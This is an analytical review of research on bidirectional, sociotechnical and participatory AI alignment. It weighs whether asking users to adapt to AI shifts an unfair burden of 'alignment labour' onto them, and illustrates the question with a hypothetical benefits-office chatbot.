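The study also used small sets of rules, a setting very different from a general chatbot whose users change over months. It had no group that could correct the model without seeing an explanation, so it can't separate the effects of the two directions. A fuller test would randomly assign people to four groups: one with a model that adapts to them, one with training in how the model works, one with both and one with neither. Researchers could compare the groups' work months later, including how well people catch the model's mistakes. *Co-Constructing Alignment* reports a workshop on how users want to take part in alignment, not on whether two-way alignment works better.

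## Sociotechnical and participatory alignment, and the burden on users

Any test of two-way alignment would also have to measure the burden that adapting places on people. A system can look well aligned because its users constantly check and correct it. Two other approaches are relevant to this burden. Sociotechnical alignment judges AI by how it behaves in its social setting, including the people and institutions around it. Participatory alignment gives the people who use a system, or are affected by it, a direct role in shaping its behaviour.

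### Two meanings of "sociotechnical"

Some researchers use "sociotechnical" to explain where harm comes from. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* quotes Weidinger and colleagues on this: "The interaction of technical and social components determines whether risk manifests." For example, a chatbot might correctly state the maximum adult dose of a painkiller, and a test of the model alone would miss the danger. A pharmacist can use that answer safely, but a parent with a sick toddler may not, and what happens next depends partly on the label on the bottle and on whether anyone answers the pharmacy's phone.

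Shen and her co-authors use the quotation to support giving people the power to spot and stop risky behaviour in deployed systems, but it supports other remedies just as well. If harm comes from a combination of model, people and institutions, changing any of them might prevent it, and the quotation gives no reason to start with the user.

The other meaning concerns standards of conduct. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) uses the term for the social desirability of AI behaviour, for example whether a system is fair and respectful. The paper distinguishes values, which are broad goals such as equality, from norms, which are expectations tied to a role or situation, such as disclosing one's sources. Morals are judgements of right and wrong, and carry more force than most everyday norms.

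By that scheme, Shen's survey conflates values with moral duties. It takes its list of values from Schwartz, but it defines alignment with values as AI doing what people morally ought to do. Wealth is on the list, and someone can value wealth without thinking that anybody has a moral duty to pursue it.

A system can meet the standards of conduct and still be part of a harmful arrangement. For example, a debt collector's chatbot might treat every caller politely and fairly while the company uses it to keep callers from reaching anyone who could correct a mistaken bill.

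### What 281 papers left unspecified

Dönmez and Falenska think researchers should specify the behaviour they want from a system, the standard that makes it desirable, the method for modelling or evaluating it, and the theory that justifies these choices. To see how often researchers do so, they searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing papers, for work from 2022 to 2025. Of 37,260 abstracts, 1,089 contained at least two of their keywords. Removing papers on unrelated topics left 790, and three annotators read their titles and abstracts. They judged 497 to be about alignment, of which 281 dealt with text and had a sociotechnical focus.

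The annotators then labelled the behaviour each paper was trying to produce, and their most common label was "underspecified". That count probably overstates the problem somewhat, because they worked from titles and abstracts, and a paper may specify its target in the body. But Dönmez and Falenska also closely read all the papers on values, morals and culture, along with selected papers on other subjects. They found that researchers often failed to define the population a system was meant to suit and rarely gave a theoretical reason for their design choices. In 75 papers, researchers treated alignment mainly as optimising for preferences, and they generally used people's ratings as a proxy for the values behind them.

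A model fitted to raters from an undefined population will tend to suit people like those raters, while other users have to rephrase, translate or double-check. If the researchers never said whom they had in mind, it is also hard to identify who is doing this extra work.

### What twelve researchers wanted to do

In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Anne Arzberger and colleagues asked users what part they wanted to play in alignment. Twelve researchers, in fields from machine learning to the humanities, kept "misalignment diaries" about using language models in their work. They noted what they asked for, where the answer went wrong, what they did about it and whether that helped. Two weeks later, the first of four workshops began, each lasting about three hours with a different group. Participants discussed which values had been at stake and sketched better ways of responding.

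The diaries contain more everyday failures than abstract ethical violations. One participant asked for publications on movements against slavery and got mostly American material. Another asked for advice on handling distress among research participants, and the model suggested that excluding people in a mental health crisis would make the study less faithful to lived experience.

Arzberger and colleagues derived four roles from the participants' ideas. A calibrator adjusts the model to the task, and a sensemaker works out how the model interprets the world before deciding how to treat its answers. A boundary setter decides when to limit or avoid using the model. A community steward helps develop shared norms, for example by contributing to a common library of prompts.

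Several groups deliberately chose not to use the model, especially one whose members wanted to work responsibly with vulnerable people. One participant proposed a daily limit on use, and another wanted the model to prompt users to consider when it was likely to be helpful. These are good ideas for people who have an alternative, such as a researcher who can go back to the library, but someone whose landlord or benefits office answers only through a chatbot can't choose to stop using it.

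The researchers recruited all 12 participants through personal academic networks, so the study shows a range of things users might want but not how common each one is. Several of the proposed interfaces were also abstract. Arzberger and colleagues warn that participation may be only for show unless developers build ways for users' input to change what the model does.

Arzberger and colleagues describe Shen's 2024 survey, an earlier work on user-driven alignment, as "top-down and conceptual", and in their view it prescribes roles for users. The criticism has some merit, since Shen's team derived the framework from published papers and their own discussions. But Arzberger and colleagues also cite the survey to support a principle they share with it, that alignment has to be shaped with users and not merely achieved for them.

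### The burden objection

A more serious worry is that if a framework includes aligning humans to AI, users will end up doing work that developers should do. This alignment labour is the time, skill and effort people spend noticing, correcting and negotiating an AI system's behaviour. The objection depends on three premises, some better supported than others.

One concern is that the framework gives human adaptation as much weight as changes to AI. Shen and her co-authors write that "equal emphasis must be placed on" aligning humans to AI, but they are asking AI practitioners to study and support adaptation as seriously as they study models, not asking users for half the effort. The risk to users is indirect, because a company with a good course on working around a fault may feel less pressure to fix it.

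The next premise is that adapting takes effort, which some people can spare more easily than others. Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025), in *Alignment Debt*, surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria about the work they do when a system doesn't fit their circumstances. They could classify 385 of them:

| Type of misfit | Example | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural and linguistic | The system misreads an accent or dialect | 51.9% |
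| Infrastructural | Mobile data costs more than the answer is worth | 43.1% |
| Epistemic | An answer is confident but wrong for the local context | 33.8% |
| Interaction | The user has to learn special ways of prompting | 14.0% |

Among people who reported epistemic problems, 91.5% checked the system's output, compared with 80.8% of the others. The difference is modest, and the 80.8% may be more striking, because it means checking was routine even for people without this complaint. People with more types of misfit also consulted more sources, but the correlation was weak (0.147). Checking can't solve every problem, such as a slow connection, and it may use up more paid data.

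Oyemike and colleagues' survey shows that this work is common and takes different forms for different people, though without a comparison group in a richer country it can't show that Kenyans and Nigerians do more of it than, say, Canadians. The much smaller diary study also suggests that the work is common and varied. The group with the most technical experience was more willing to troubleshoot, while a participant from another group knew no prompting tricks and had little interest in learning any. Another participant spent longer prompting a model for a drawing than it would have taken to draw it by hand.

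Some of the work is emotional. In *User-Driven Value Alignment*, Fan, Pei and colleagues (2025) examined 77 social media posts about discriminatory remarks by AI companions, which are chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. They also interviewed 20 experienced users who had tried to correct such remarks. (Their co-author Hong Shen is not Hua Shen.) The users had seven strategies, including gentle persuasion and getting angry. When a companion insults a group its user belongs to, the user may be both hurt by the remark and left to correct it. Fan and colleagues see correcting companions as a form of agency that designers should support, and they may well be right. But they interviewed only users who had made the effort, so the interviews provide little evidence about those who gave up.

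The last premise, that people who are told to adapt will get the blame when things go wrong while developers are excused, has the least evidence behind it. Arzberger and colleagues warn that their approach risks "shifting alignment labour onto users" who lack the time, capacity or desire for it. They conclude that taking part should be optional, that systems should ask for input only when it is likely to matter, and that developers and deployers remain responsible for harms and biased defaults. They don't document a case of misplaced blame.

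No critic appears to have made the burden objection against Shen by name, though researchers raise it about similar proposals, sometimes their own. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* comes close to applying it to Shen. It cites Shen's survey with approval and separately discusses "repair burden distribution", meaning who does the work of noticing and correcting misalignment.

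Experiments on mutual adaptation can easily miss this burden. *Co-Alignment* (2025) presents a method in which humans and AI adapt to each other, and reports a 46% improvement in what it calls synergy. But it tested the method with surrogates in place of people, and surrogates don't get tired or have other demands on their time. The paper calls for tests with people next. It also acknowledges that its mathematical limits on AI's influence can't settle how much influence over human thinking is appropriate.

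### The supporters' reply

Shen's survey contains material for a reply. It describes the two-way view as putting people "in a position of agency". The auditing and regulation it lists under aligning humans to AI are work for institutions, as is designing interfaces through which people can check AI output. Its guidance on this direction is explicitly for HCI researchers and user experience designers.

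Shen and colleagues also want the effort users put into feedback to improve AI systems. A user who reports an error can spare others from it, but only if someone acts on the report. Otherwise, every user has to discover the same error again.

This answers much of the objection, but one passage in the survey complicates that answer. Under "Updating Human Mental Model of AI", Shen and her co-authors recommend recalibrating people's confidence specifically when AI is not aligned with them. This is sensible as a temporary warning, because users need to know about the misalignment. But developers still have to fix it, and the passage doesn't mention doing so.

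Half of Shen's framework is about developers improving AI, but it has no rule for which direction should come first when either could deal with a particular failure. The responsibility rule in *Co-Constructing Alignment* would fill much of that gap, and Shen could adopt it without changing the rest of her framework. The burden objection is therefore stronger against this omission than against the idea of two directions.

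### Adapting institutions, or adapting to AI's needs

Two proposals from September 2026 also turn alignment around, with very different aims. Their similar wording is no evidence that either came from Shen.

*On Reverse Alignment* (Scully, 2026) introduces an agenda proposed by Glen Weyl and backed by a founding coalition of 27 experts. Reverse alignment means creating and redesigning institutions, norms, skills and governance so that societies can use AI safely and share its benefits widely. The argument, drawn from economic history, is that a new technology delivers its promised gains only after the organisations around it have changed. Weyl compares spending on AI to spending on the railroads, and says that "the social investments in adapting to these technologies are minimal". His group has in mind institutions such as continuous public deliberation and organisations that manage people's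 data collectively.

This approach puts most of the work of adapting on organisations with staff and budgets, so the burden objection applies less to it than to a programme of user training. Individuals still have to do some of the adapting, because the definition includes skills. The approach is also still an agenda, and Scully was inviting readers to help set up a pilot.

In *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, Degroot (2026) argues that humanity should align itself with AI's needs as well as aligning AI with its own. He asks what people owe to their "potential synthetic descendants", and sees echoes of imperialism and colonialism in the exploitation of increasingly capable machines. He thinks these echoes should change how people approach alignment even if machines can never truly think as humans do.

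Shen and Weyl want people and institutions to adapt for the sake of human beings, whereas Degroot wants people to adapt partly for the sake of machines. His case for duties to AI depends heavily on whether a machine can have needs of its own, beyond what its owners need to run it. If it can't, there may still be reasons for restraint, based on what exploiting humanlike machines does to people or how a powerful AI might respond, but these don't show that people have duties to AI.

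### A benefits office gives wrong advice

Suppose a claimant asks a benefits office's chatbot whether she has to report three weeks of temporary work. The chatbot tells her she doesn't, relying on a rule that expired in the spring. Four months later the office demands £900 back. The approaches would call on different people to act:

| Approach | Who must act | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Aligning AI to humans | The developer and the office | Correct the answer and test related ones |
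| Aligning humans to AI | The office, auditors and regulators, but also claimants | Publish the error rate, audit the chatbot and teach people when to check it |
| Pluralistic alignment | The office, after consulting different groups of claimants | Little about the rule itself, which has one right answer, but more about language and how cautious to be |
| Human-centered AI | Interface designers | Show the rule and its date, and offer a caseworker before the claimant relies on the answer |
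| Sociotechnical, as a source of risk | The office's managers | Find out why nobody updated the rule and why she had no one else to ask |
| Sociotechnical, as social desirability | Whoever commissioned the chatbot | State in advance what counts as good advice, for whom and why |
| Participatory alignment | The office, with claimants who volunteer | Let them report errors and help set priorities, and keep a route that avoids the chatbot |
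| Reverse alignment | Legislators and the head of the office | Change the rules so that claimants don't pay for official mistakes |
| Degroot's proposal | Nobody, as far as the debt is concerned | Consider whether the chatbot has needs that count |

Most of these measures are compatible, and a sensible office would combine several. The dispute is over what the office may leave to claimants. If 6,000 people ask the same question before anyone corrects the chatbot, and each spends 20 minutes checking the answer by phone, they will spend a total of 2,000 hours. An official might update the rule and test the new answer in two days. It would be reasonable to advise claimants to double-check during those two days, but that advice would not justify leaving the error in place afterwards.

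None of this cancels the claimant's £900 debt. Better training might protect her next time, and a corrected model will protect other people. But only the office, or an appeal body with power over it, can decide that she doesn't have to repay money she kept on its advice.
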